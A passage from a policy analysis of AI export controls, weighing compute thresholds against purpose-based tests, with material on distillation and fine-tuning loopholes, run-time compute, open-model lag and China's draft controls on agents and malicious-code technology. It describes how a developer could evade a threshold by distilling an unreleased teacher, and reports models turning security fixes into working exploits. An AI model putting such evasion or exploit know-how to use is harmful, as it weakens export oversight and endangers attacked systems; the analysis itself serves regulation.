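| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

These rates are easy to confuse with the rate at which prices fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of using a trained model to reach a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about five to ten each year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, neither of which changes the number of operations needed to train a model.

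Epoch AI explains why the estimates are so poor. To make them, researchers look for models that reach the same benchmark score with less compute than earlier ones, but developers often keep their compute figures secret, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Some statistical methods also assume that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given time, and dropping that assumption could make one of the published rates as much as nine times slower.

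How long a threshold lasts also depends on where the efficiency gains come from. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. Developers replaced an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and they later rebalanced training towards smaller models and more data. Both changes help more at larger scale. In an experiment that Epoch AI describes, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most progress depends on scale in this way, a small group with little compute gains less from it than the headline rates suggest, and a threshold lasts longer against such groups. However, the paper extrapolates to 10^23 operations from experiments that stopped at 10^18. Epoch AI also thinks that much of the progress comes from better data,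 since models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency improves gradually and that nobody is evading the rule by using better methods, so a regulator can adjust the threshold. That works for a while, but *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that thresholds would have to keep falling until small, unmonitored computing clusters were enough to train a dangerous model, and that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable once a single consumer chip was enough. As a rough guide to the timing, one A100 chip running for a year at its rated speed performs about 10^22 operations. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would be within that chip's yearly capacity after about eight years. If it fell tenfold each year, this would take four years.

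### Building on existing models

A developer can also use less compute through distillation, which means training a new model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger existing one (the teacher). The student's compute total leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) collects measurements of the saving. In one comparison, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. Orca, a small model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. The saving can be larger if the student only has to come close to the teacher's performance. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute.

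Developers with little compute have the most reason to use distillation, and many of them publish their weights. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Zhipu, which now operates as Z.ai, makes the GLM series of open models.

Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a developer could use distillation to get around a compute threshold. The developer trains a teacher model with, say, 2 × 10^26 operations and never releases it, then distils it into a student with 2 × 10^25 operations and publishes the student. The two propose covering any student whose teacher exceeded the threshold, or assuming that reusing a model cuts training compute by up to tenfold, which would in effect lower the threshold for such models from 10^26 to 10^25.

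Both remedies would catch the student model in this example, but the first depends on knowing which teacher was used and how it was trained. A developer who distils a rival's closed model through an API will not know how much compute the rival used. The second remedy doesn't need this information, but it would apply to many models because synthetic text is now common in training data. Applying it to every model trained on some synthetic data would in effect lower the general threshold. It seems better to limit the first remedy to teachers that the developer controls, because the developer knows how those models were trained and has the strongest incentive to use them to evade the threshold.

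Similar savings exist in reinforcement learning. In "kickstarting", a trained model demonstrates a task to a new one, which can end up outperforming it. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an experiment in which the new model caught up with one trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps. They also discuss model expansion, in which a trained model is enlarged and trained further, and put the compute saving at 20% to 76%. At 76%, a model that would have taken 2 × 10^26 operations from scratch takes 4.8 × 10^25. Expansion may start from a model below the threshold and end with another below it, so a rule that adds up the compute of both stages may still miss the enlarged model.

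For fine-tuning, they would count the extra compute only if it exceeds 15% of the original. They derive this figure from a scaling law under which about 14.4% more compute lowers the loss by 2%, roughly the smallest improvement that stands out from random variation. This threshold is stricter than the 25% in the US rule and the one-third in the EU's guidelines. It still relies on the assumption that small amounts of training bring small gains. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an exception in which training with a different mix of objectives drastically improved performance using 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

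### Compute spent when the model runs

A developer or user can also improve a finished model's performance by using more compute on each answer. The model may reason at length before answering, or a program may pick the best of many attempts. A training-compute threshold cannot account for this extra compute, because most of it is used after release and the amount depends on the user.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute to answer a question can improve a model's performance as much as training it with about 100 times the compute. In mathematics and programming, using 100,000 to a million times the usual compute can match a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. By the first estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations could do what normally requires training with 10^26.

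Running a model this way for millions of customers is expensive, which limits the effect on ordinary products. Someone who needs only a few answers can afford it much more easily. The example model from the previous section, with 50 billion active parameters, uses about 10^11 operations per token, so a 1,000-token answer takes 10^14. A thousand times as much compute is 10^17 operations, or about five minutes' work for one A100 at its rated speed. A million times as much would take the chip just under four days. The cost in practice is higher because the model needs several chips to hold its weights. A small group trying to solve one hard problem, such as finding a way into a particular network, could afford that.

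Leading developers have also moved compute from pretraining to later stages of training. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI news site Transformer, many people found OpenAI's GPT-4.5 disappointing in February 2025 and concluded that bigger pretraining runs had stopped paying off. GPT-5, released that August, used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on further training of a smaller model, according to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The same analysts expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6, so this was probably not the start of a long decline. Still, a company's newest and best model may have used less training compute than the one it replaces.

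The better way to account for run-time compute is to set the training threshold lower and test the models above it with plenty of run-time compute. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend adding run-time compute to the total instead, but a drafter cannot do this for an open model because nobody knows at release how much its users will use.

### Small models for biology

A specialised model can be dangerous with much less compute than a general one. A model that designs proteins or predicts the effects of mutations does not have to learn history or programming, and it trains on sequences of DNA or amino acids rather than on most of the internet. When Epoch AI searched in mid-2025 for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, it found none in biology.

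Evo 2, an open model of DNA that the Arc Institute in California released with several partners in 2025, is among the largest. It has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters, each of which counts as a token, so the usual formula gives 2.2 × 10^24 operations. That is a forty-fifth of 10^26. (Its developers left out viruses that infect humans, which affects the danger more than the compute does.)

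The 2023 executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. Evo 2 exceeds the lower threshold, but limiting it to models trained mainly on biological data creates a new problem of definition. Suppose a general model takes 10^25 operations to train and 5% of its training data is biological sequences. About 5 × 10^23 operations go to training on biological data, five times the lower threshold, but that threshold does not apply because most of the data is not biological. A drafter could instead count the operations used to train on biological data, regardless of the model's other training data.

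Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute may be dangerous, and would leave part of the problem to other laws. For export control, that could mean a separate list entry for biological models, defined by purpose or training data, with compute used at most to exempt the smallest models. Scaling laws for text give little guidance on where to set that exemption, because they describe how well a model predicts words, not how well the proteins it designs work in a laboratory.

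### Large models with no special danger

A compute threshold can also catch too much, restricting a model only because its training took a lot of compute. Epoch AI's 2025 list of models probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP includes three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3. They can produce convincing fakes but are of little use to someone writing malicious code. The EU avoids some of this by applying its threshold only to general-purpose models. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's guide *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers* explains that a model trained only to play chess or transcribe speech is exempt however much compute it took. The firm expects disputes about how general a model has to be.

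A compute threshold wrongly catches many more old models than narrow ones. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations and scores 126 in Epoch AI's data, 22 points below Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI says an 8-point gap is similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If a company published a model like the original GPT-4 today, the model would exceed the EU's threshold but add nothing to what people can already download.

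As hardware prices fall, a fixed threshold catches more models that don't need restricting, because smaller and poorer developers can afford to train models above it. Heim and Koessler give this as a reason to raise a threshold over time, along with any evidence that the models above it are safe. They give improving algorithms as a reason to lower it. A fixed threshold can therefore become too low and too high at the same time, restricting an inefficient model that nobody worries about while missing an efficient one that is more capable.

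### How many models the thresholds cover

Pistillo and Villalobos report that at the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 operations and none was known to exceed 10^26. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 and could not rule out another 22. It estimated that two of the 33, Grok-3 and (more speculatively) Claude Opus 4, exceeded 10^26. Grok 4 followed in July and was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI in its 2026 overview.

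Nobody outside the companies can count exactly how many models exceed a compute threshold, because many developers disclose neither the size of a model nor the amount of training data. When it has no better information, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in its tests. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80, and over 200 by the start of 2030. It does not count fine-tuned versions separately. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported in April 2026 that tens more models were about to exceed the EU's threshold.

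Few of these 33 models are open. The open ones include Llama 3.1-405B from Meta, Nemotron-4 340B from Nvidia and Mistral Large 2, whose weights anyone can download, though Mistral's licence restricts commercial use. Most of the more recent open models took less compute to train. Epoch AI has compute estimates for eight leading ones released between May 2025 and January 2026 by DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot, and all are between 4.0 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24. Larger open models, such as Kimi K3, have appeared since, and some may well have crossed 10^25. A rule at 10^26 would have applied to none of the eight, although several outscored every model that existed when the US government first chose that number.

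### How far open models trail closed ones

A threshold that misses open models matters more now that they trail closed models by months rather than years. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. *Open-weight models*, a collection of Epoch AI's findings, gives a lag of three months for October 2025, so the gap had not narrowed. It also reports a longer lag in computer security, where GLM-5.3, the best open model in October 2026, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

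The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost half. Part of the difference may be an artefact, because private tests often use open models hosted by outside companies, some of which run them badly. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* argues that the lag also moves in cycles, in which one laboratory jumps ahead with a new method, such as training models to reason, and the others then work out how it was done. An average of four months can therefore include a long lag at the start of a cycle and almost none at the end.

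An open model that is six months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's collection also includes a test in which GLM-5.3 started from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each.

A government that finds a dangerous skill in a closed model has perhaps four to seven months to choose a lower threshold and bring it into force before an open model has the same skill. The US rule on model weights gave companies 120 days just to comply.

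### Hooker's critique and the reply

In July 2024, Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models regularly outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier, and nobody can predict well which abilities will appear at which scale. She also objected that many techniques that improve a model are "completely ignored by compute thresholds since they don't contribute to training FLOP". She still recommended thresholds, but ones that adjust as models change, along with an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

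Heim and Koessler answered that Hooker had identified real problems but misjudged the purpose of the thresholds, since compute should only be an initial filter. Better proxies exist, including capability, but a regulator cannot measure them early or cheaply enough to use them on every model.

Using compute as a first filter, followed by an examination, is a good answer to the complaint that compute catches too much, because an old-fashioned model that crosses the threshold can pass the examination and avoid restriction. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that compute catches too little, because later stages never examine a model that the filter misses. The evidence since 2024 has mostly strengthened Hooker's case that compute catches too little. A filter at 10^26 would not have selected Kimi K2.5 for examination.

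To keep compute useful as a filter, a government would have to set the threshold low. As of May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23. That is far more than the 33 above 10^25, but very few compared with the 200,000 text-generation models that Özcan and colleagues counted on Hugging Face. Most of those are modified versions, which Epoch AI does not count. A threshold of 10^23 or 10^24 would still have exempted nearly everyone, and it would have caught all eight of the open models discussed above. Such a low threshold would be practical only if crossing it had mild consequences at first, such as a notice and a short standard test.

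### Revising the number

In the 1990s, the United States restricted computer exports with a similar threshold, based on speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From January 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell a machine faster than 2,000 MTOPS to military users in countries including China, Russia and India. As chips got faster, the government announced higher limits of 6,500 MTOPS in 1999, 12,500 and then 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002, a 95-fold increase in six years.

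The increases still came late, partly because a 1997 act of Congress made the government wait 180 days before some of them could take effect. In 1999 Apple could advertise an ordinary desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as a supercomputer that the export rules treated as a weapon. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in December 2000 that the controls were ineffective. Buyers could link permitted machines into a cluster as powerful as a restricted machine, much as a developer can now build on permitted models.

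Officials in the 1990s knew which way to move the threshold, but with AI models the direction depends on the government's aim. A government that wants to keep a certain skill away from small groups has to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. If it wants to deny a rival the best models, it has to raise the threshold as the models the rival can already build or download improve. A government with both aims therefore needs two thresholds.

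A drafter also can't write the fall in compute into the law as a formula, because the estimates vary too widely. With Epoch AI's range of two- to fiftyfold a year, a threshold that starts at 10^26 would have to drop to somewhere between 2.5 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^22 after two years. Somebody has to look at the current models and decide where to set it. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update its threshold of 10^26 from January 2027. Under the projections above, about 30 models would already have crossed that threshold by the first revision.

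The AI Act already allows the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold, or add other indicators, by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require reopening the Act. The Commission's research arm published studies on the threshold and related questions in October 2025, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). Six months later, according to Bertuzzi, experts and member governments were urging an update and the Commission had still not committed to one. Officials have a respectable reason to wait, because companies want to know the rules before they plan a training run. A law can overcome this delay by setting an expiry date, so that the threshold lapses unless the regulator confirms or changes it. Given the lag between closed and open models, the regulator should review the threshold at least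 every six months.

A relative threshold adjusts automatically as the largest training run grows, for instance by covering every model trained with more than a tenth of that run's compute. This keeps the regulator's workload manageable. In Epoch AI's median projection, about 11 notable models a year fall in that range by 2030, while the number above a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP passes 200. But a relative threshold rises about fivefold a year, as the largest runs do, and stops covering more and more models that would have caused alarm a few years earlier, so it suits only a government whose concern is the frontier.

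The threshold can also rise with the best published model, as it did in the US rule's allowance for closed models built on open ones. But the US rule measured the best published model by its training compute, which is a poor guide to what people can already do with it. An inefficient model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would raise the threshold even if it were no better than Kimi K2.5, which was trained with 5.8 × 10^24 operations and would not have raised it.

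An early draft of the California bill tried to account for algorithmic progress by comparing performance. It covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a model trained in 2026 would meet that description with about 2.8 × 10^24 operations, so the definition would adjust for better algorithms without being revised. However, it required developers to predict benchmark scores before training. The final version of the bill returned to a count of operations and a minimum cost.

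## Writing a test based on what a system is for

A small model built to design toxins could stay far below any compute threshold, but a test based on purpose would still restrict it. The three main kinds of purpose test cover items designed for a certain purpose, items used mainly for that purpose, and sales to a buyer who plans a forbidden use.

Suppose a company builds a model that finds vehicles in aerial photographs. A design test depends on how and why the company built it. A main-use test depends on what most users do with it, which might be counting cars for city planners. Under an end-use test, the company could sell the model to a city planner without a licence but would need one to sell it to an artillery unit.

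### Design and main use

US export law relies heavily on the phrase "specially designed", which is a design test. Since 2013 the EAR has defined the phrase in two steps. The first step covers any item whose development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function described in a list entry. It also covers parts and software for use in or with a listed item. The second step releases some of these parts and software, such as ordinary screws. Software is also released if its developer meant it from the start for both listed and unlisted products and has records from the time to show it.

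The first step depends on the item's properties rather than anyone's intentions, and it gives a sensible result for some AI models. Suppose a company fine-tunes a general model to write malicious code and publishes the changes as a small separate file, which users add to the original weights. That file fits the definition well because it is responsible for the new skill and does little else. A large general model that can also write malicious code fits poorly, since people can use the same weights to write accounting software.

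The releases that come with the phrase apply to parts and software but not to technology. BIS's 2025 rule listed weights under 4E091, where the E stands for technology. An entry that used the phrase and treated weights as technology would have no release for models with mixed purposes unless the drafter wrote one.

A main-use test avoids arguments about what the designers had in mind, but a new model has no users yet, so the developer would have to predict its main use. The developer of an open model may never learn what that use turns out to be. The test also needs a unit of measurement. Suppose a system has 1,000 commercial customers and one military customer, a defence ministry that accounts for 60% of the tasks the system performs. Its main use is commercial by number of customers but military by number of tasks.

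### Why an end-use test fails for a public download

An end-use test depends on what the exporter knows about the buyer. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of a prohibited use, and an exporter cannot avoid liability by deliberately ignoring warning signs. The test works reasonably well for a company selling a machine to a named factory, because the seller can ask what the factory makes and refuse the sale if the answers aren't believable.

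A test based on whether the developer knows a model will be misused does not separate dangerous open models from harmless ones. The developer of an open model has no buyer to question. Suppose a million people download the model and one in 100,000 plans a forbidden use. The developer should expect about ten such users, and the chance that there are none is less than one in 20,000. If knowing that somebody will misuse the model is enough, every popular release fails the test. Requiring knowledge about a particular person would let almost every release pass, because the probability that any one downloader plans a forbidden use is only 0.001%.

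A developer could require users to state their purpose before downloading the model. People with bad intentions would lie, and an honest user could still pass the file on. If the developer checked every answer and forbade redistribution, the test might work, but the model would no longer be open. American end-use controls also generally don't cover published weights, because the weights are not subject to the EAR.

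China's temporary registration system has a similar difficulty. The Ministry of Commerce requires exporters to state what the technology is for, but a company that publishes a model's weights can only say how it hopes people will use them.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies a purpose test to AI systems, although it imposes safety duties rather than a licence requirement. It defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". Regulators look for that use in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose falls in one of several listed areas, such as selecting job applicants, assessing credit or helping to run critical infrastructure.

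The provider of a high-risk system must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, but such misuse does not make a system high-risk. If a company sells a system for sorting holiday photographs and can foresee that police forces will use it to identify suspects, the system's classification still depends on the purpose the company gave it.

General-purpose models did not fit this scheme. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for them, and lawmakers added some during negotiations that were still going on when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The final Act imposes duties on models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, whatever their developer says they are for. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines identify these models by training compute above 10^23 FLOP together with the ability to generate language, or images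 or video from text. Lawmakers began with purpose but came to rely partly on compute for models whose purpose they could not specify.

Under the Act, whoever changes the purpose of a system built on these models becomes responsible for it. A company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the duties that go with it. The chatbot's original provider would normally have to provide the company with information and documents, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

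This arrangement suits a market where regulators can find and fine the company that changed the purpose. It is much less useful for export control, which exists to keep technology away from people the government cannot reach. By the time a foreign army repurposes an open model, the weights have already left the country.

### Software for analysing satellite images

In January 2020 BIS used a design test to control exports of a narrow kind of AI software. The new control covered software "specially designed" for training a deep convolutional neural network to analyse geospatial imagery, such as satellite photographs. Networks of this kind were then the usual choice for recognising images. Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada.

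The stated purpose was only the start of the definition. The software also had to have all of four features:

- It gave the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, as examples.
- It adjusted the examples to a standard scale, colour and rotation.
- It trained the network to detect the chosen object from those examples.
- It used the trained network to find the object in new images by matching rotational patterns.

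A developer could compare its product with this list without guessing at anyone's intentions, and hardly any general software would match it by accident. But a rival product without the graphical interface would not need a licence under this entry, even if it found missile launchers equally well. The entry also covered the training software, not the weights it produces, so it is at best a template for a control on weights.

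The entry's technical detail also went out of date quickly. In October 2020 researchers at Google published the vision transformer, an image-recognition network that does not rely on convolution. Software for training such a network would fall outside the entry's wording even if it had the same purpose. BIS had put the control in a temporary series, whose entries lapse after a year unless the bureau extends them. It extended this one in 2021 and 2022. Temporary entries seem a better default for AI than permanent ones.

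### The control on intrusion software

A broader purpose test had far more problems. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries, including the United States but not China, that agree on common export-control lists and apply them through their own laws. In December 2013 its members added controls related to "intrusion software", after reports that European companies had sold spying tools to repressive governments.

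Under the definition, intrusion software had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It also had to extract or modify data, or change the normal path of a program so that the program would carry out instructions from outside. Members controlled the systems and programs for generating, operating or delivering intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. Carrying an infected laptop across a border would therefore not require a licence.

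Security researchers objected that they do much the same things as attackers. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes a program that exploits it and sends the program, with an explanation of how it works, to the company that has to fix the flaw. That explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software, so sending it to a company abroad or to a colleague who is a foreign national could require a licence.

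BIS proposed its version of the rule in May 2015 and received nearly 300 comments raising serious concerns. Google wrote that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because its staff discuss flaws across borders in emails, bug trackers and chat messages. That autumn HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, reportedly because it was legally difficult to move exploits out of Japan. BIS did not adopt the proposal.

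In December 2017, the members revised the control by replacing "operation" with "command and control", a term that better fits an attacker's server for directing infected machines than a researcher's test program. They also exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to a cyber incident. The United States brought in its own version in March 2022, with a licence exception for many ordinary exports. The exception does not apply if the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a computer system without the system owner's permission.

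These repairs depend on the recipient or the use. Vulnerability disclosure, for example, means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it so that it gets fixed. A researcher who emails a software company can meet that condition, but a developer who publishes a bug-finding model for everyone cannot, even if most downloaders are defenders. The 2017 revision therefore protected private cooperation between researchers but gives little guidance for open weights. The original control failed because it described attacks by their technical functions, most of which defenders also need.

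### Agents in China's draft

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, usually a model combined with software that lets it use tools. China's draft would prohibit the export of agents that meet both a purpose test and set performance figures. The wording in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) covers agents "specially or mainly" used for critical information infrastructure, the defence industry, core government affairs and other highly sensitive settings, if they perform at a high level. Global Times described them in English only as agents that "serve" these sectors, which makes the item sound much broader than it is.

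*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣智慧, 2026), an article in the magazine 南风窗, gives the figures that define high performance. The figures come from the draft's entries for restricted agents, which need an export licence whatever their purpose.

| Ability | What the agent must reach |
|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with at least 80% accuracy in the breakdown and 90% success on the steps |
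| Coordination | Runs at least 60 cooperating agents at once, takes at most twice as long as a single agent, and is at least 85% consistent |
| Tool use | Supports at least 200 third-party tools, picks the right one at least 90% of the time, and succeeds at least 90% of the time when combining three or more |
| Fast decisions | Plans at least 20 steps deep or runs at least 10 agents at once; responds within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least 10 units; beats 90% of humans on standard game benchmarks |

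An agent that meets any one of the first three rows is restricted and needs a licence, whatever its purpose. The last row is a separate category, and an agent must meet all of its conditions. Purpose only determines whether a restricted agent moves to the prohibited list, where no licence is available.

The numbers are less exact than they look. If an agent succeeds on 90% of steps and its errors are independent, it completes a 20-step chain only about 12% of the time (0.9^20). To finish half of such chains, it would have to succeed on almost 97% of steps. An agent could therefore meet the planning figures and still usually fail at long tasks, unless it can notice and repair its mistakes. A success rate also means little without a fixed set of tasks, since the same agent may do well at booking travel and badly at repairing software. As 荣智慧 reports them, the figures for the first three abilities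 are not tied to specific tasks.

Several of these figures describe the software around the model rather than its weights. A developer could publish an agent that supports 199 tools or runs 59 agents at once, and a user could raise either number by editing the program or adding connections. A developer that published only the weights would arguably not be exporting an agent, even though users could build one from the weights. For open models, a drafter would do better to measure what the model achieves with a standard set of tools than to count the tools it comes with.

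The last row shows why performance alone is a poor guide to purpose. 荣智慧 connects its criterion with military technology but points out that game-playing systems from companies such as Tencent and NetEase may also meet it, because they already outplay top professionals at *Honor of Kings* and *StarCraft II*. Selling the finished game abroad would not need a licence, but transferring the decision-making engine behind it could need one. The condition about sensitive settings keeps such an engine off the prohibited list, so here the purpose test narrows a performance test that would otherwise be too broad.

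According to 荣智慧, Meta's takeover of Manus gave the Chinese government an important push towards these controls. Manus, a general-purpose agent developed in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and that December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the deal in April 2026, and in August Manus said it was independent again. The prohibited item would not have covered Manus, which is an assistant for ordinary users. Only the restricted entries, with their performance figures, could apply to a product like that. If the aim is to keep valuable know-how at home, purpose is the wrong test, because an agent can be commercially valuable without having a defence or government purpose.

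In an interview with Global Times, researcher Zhao Qiuyan praised the draft for linking regulation to end use, citing its different treatment of "core" and "important" large models. But that distinction depends on a model's training data, and the item on agents fits Zhao's description better.

The phrase "specially or mainly" could still cause disputes. "Specially" suggests a system made for one kind of customer, while "mainly" allows other kinds as long as they are a minority. An agent that schedules maintenance for factories could run a power grid with few changes. If its developer sells it to forty factories and one grid operator, it probably stays off the prohibited list, although someone planning an attack on the grid could learn just as much from the version abroad. As in the United States, exporters must classify their own technology under the registration rules, 央视新闻 reports.

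### Malicious code and vulnerability discovery

The draft also defines two cyber items by what the technology does. It would prohibit the export of "AI-driven malicious code generation and mutation technology", in AFP's translation (*China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Mutation means rewriting a malicious program so that security software no longer recognises it. The draft would restrict, but not prohibit, the export of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, which means using AI to find flaws in software. According to 央视新闻, the ministry explained the prohibition by saying that such technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, or to get around national security defences.

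Rules can reasonably treat finding flaws differently from producing malware. Defenders search for flaws every day, and a ban on exporting the tools they use would repeat the mistake the Wassenaar members made in 2013. Defenders have less need to produce new malware, though some do so to test whether their own systems would detect it. But the two activities overlap, because a model that finds a flaw can often write a program to exploit it. Whether that program is malicious depends on whether its user has permission to attack the target.

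It is harder to tell whether the prohibited item covers a general model that can write such programs. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) discusses the draft alongside Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3. In tests by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 carried out a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In another set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for the Claude model. Anthropic ran both tests in isolated environments, so they measure skill rather than actual misuse.

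GLM-5.3 was nearly as good at these tasks as the closed model, but it was not designed as a hacking tool. Z.ai said that the model's cyber skills had improved faster than the company expected during the training stages after pretraining. If that is right, an honest statement of the model's purpose would have given no warning of those skills. The draft does not name GLM-5.3, and the existing version is exempt anyway because its weights are public. Whether its successor is prohibited would depend on what "malicious code generation technology" means. If it means a system made to generate malicious code, the draft would not cover the successor. If it means any system able to do so, the draft could prohibit most strong coding models, so a drafter should state explicitly which meaning applies.

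### When users change the purpose

An experiment published in 2022 undermines a purpose test's assumption that a system keeps its purpose after export. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, searched for new medicines with an AI system that normally avoided molecules it predicted would be toxic. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, researchers at the company and their co-authors reversed that objective. In under six hours the system proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical warfare agents and new molecules it predicted would be even more toxic.

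Nobody made any of these molecules, so their toxicity remained a prediction, and an attacker would still need ingredients, equipment and considerable skill to make them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how much closer the system would bring someone to a working weapon, but it shows how weak a purpose test would be here. The company had designed its system to find medicines, and all its records would have accurately shown that purpose. Only the reversed version had a forbidden purpose, and a foreign user who downloaded the original could have made the same change after export.

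The Chemical Weapons Convention has long used a purpose test. It allows toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes, and only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". An inspector can compare the amount of a chemical in a warehouse with what the factory plausibly needs. Inspectors cannot use quantity to check the purpose of model weights, because a laboratory looking for medicines and one looking for poisons each need one copy of the same file.

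In a military example, Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, including some at institutes of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama with 13 billion parameters for military intelligence and decision-making. They fine-tuned it on about 100,000 military dialogue records, far less data than pretraining uses, and did not say whether anyone had put the resulting model into service. Meta replied that a single outdated model hardly mattered given how much China was investing in AI.

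The marginal risk was therefore probably small, but the case still counts against purpose tests. Meta had published a general language model, and the licence's ban on military use did not stop the researchers from turning it into a military tool. Within days of the report, Meta announced that it would allow American defence and national security agencies and their contractors to use Llama, which changed the permitted purposes but not the weights.

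Developers can easily change a model's declared purpose because it has no effect on how the model works. Replacing "battlefield planning" with "logistics planning" in the documentation leaves the model's capabilities intact, whereas cutting training compute by 90% to escape a threshold usually reduces them. Officials can look for other evidence of a developer's true purpose, but they may find none for a general model, because its developer wants it to do as many things as possible, some of which happen to be dangerous.

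### Where a purpose test works

Purpose tests have worked better for narrow tools, because a narrow tool's design often shows its use. For example, few buyers would have a legitimate use for a server program that controls thousands of infected computers without their owners' knowledge. A model's design could also show its use if the developer trained it to pick targets for a particular missile, or fine-tuned it to rewrite malware until security software stopped detecting it. The developer can't make such a system look general by changing its marketing, since its training objective, inputs and outputs all reflect the job it was made for.

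This suggests defining a system's purpose through its features, as BIS did for geospatial software, while avoiding features that a developer could drop without making the system less capable, such as a graphical interface or a particular type of network. For a cyber entry, a better feature would be that the developer rewarded the model in training for evading security software. A developer who removed that training would also remove much of the skill that worries the government.

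Even a narrow definition will include some legitimate tools. Companies hire testers to attack their systems, and those testers may want a model with this training. In a private sale, the exporter can ask who the customer is and whether it has permission to attack the target. The exporter can't ask this of everyone who downloads an open model, so the drafter has to decide in advance whether the benefit to testers justifies letting everyone else have it too.

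Suppose that in the invented example of 1,000 open models, two of the five dangerous ones are narrow tools made for harmful jobs and the other three are general models with a dangerous skill. A well-written purpose test might catch both narrow tools and restrict two harmless models by mistake. Half of the restricted models would then be dangerous, compared with about one in six under the test in the original example. But the purpose test would miss the three general models no matter how carefully officials enforced it.

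How much those misses matter depends on who builds the dangerous models. If the main worry is a small model that someone has fine-tuned for attacks or pathogen design, a purpose test is easy to apply and fairly precise, and it catches models that a compute threshold misses. If the worry is a model like GLM-5.3, which became good at hacking while its developer was improving it at many things, the test has to measure hacking skill directly.

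## Writing a test based on training data

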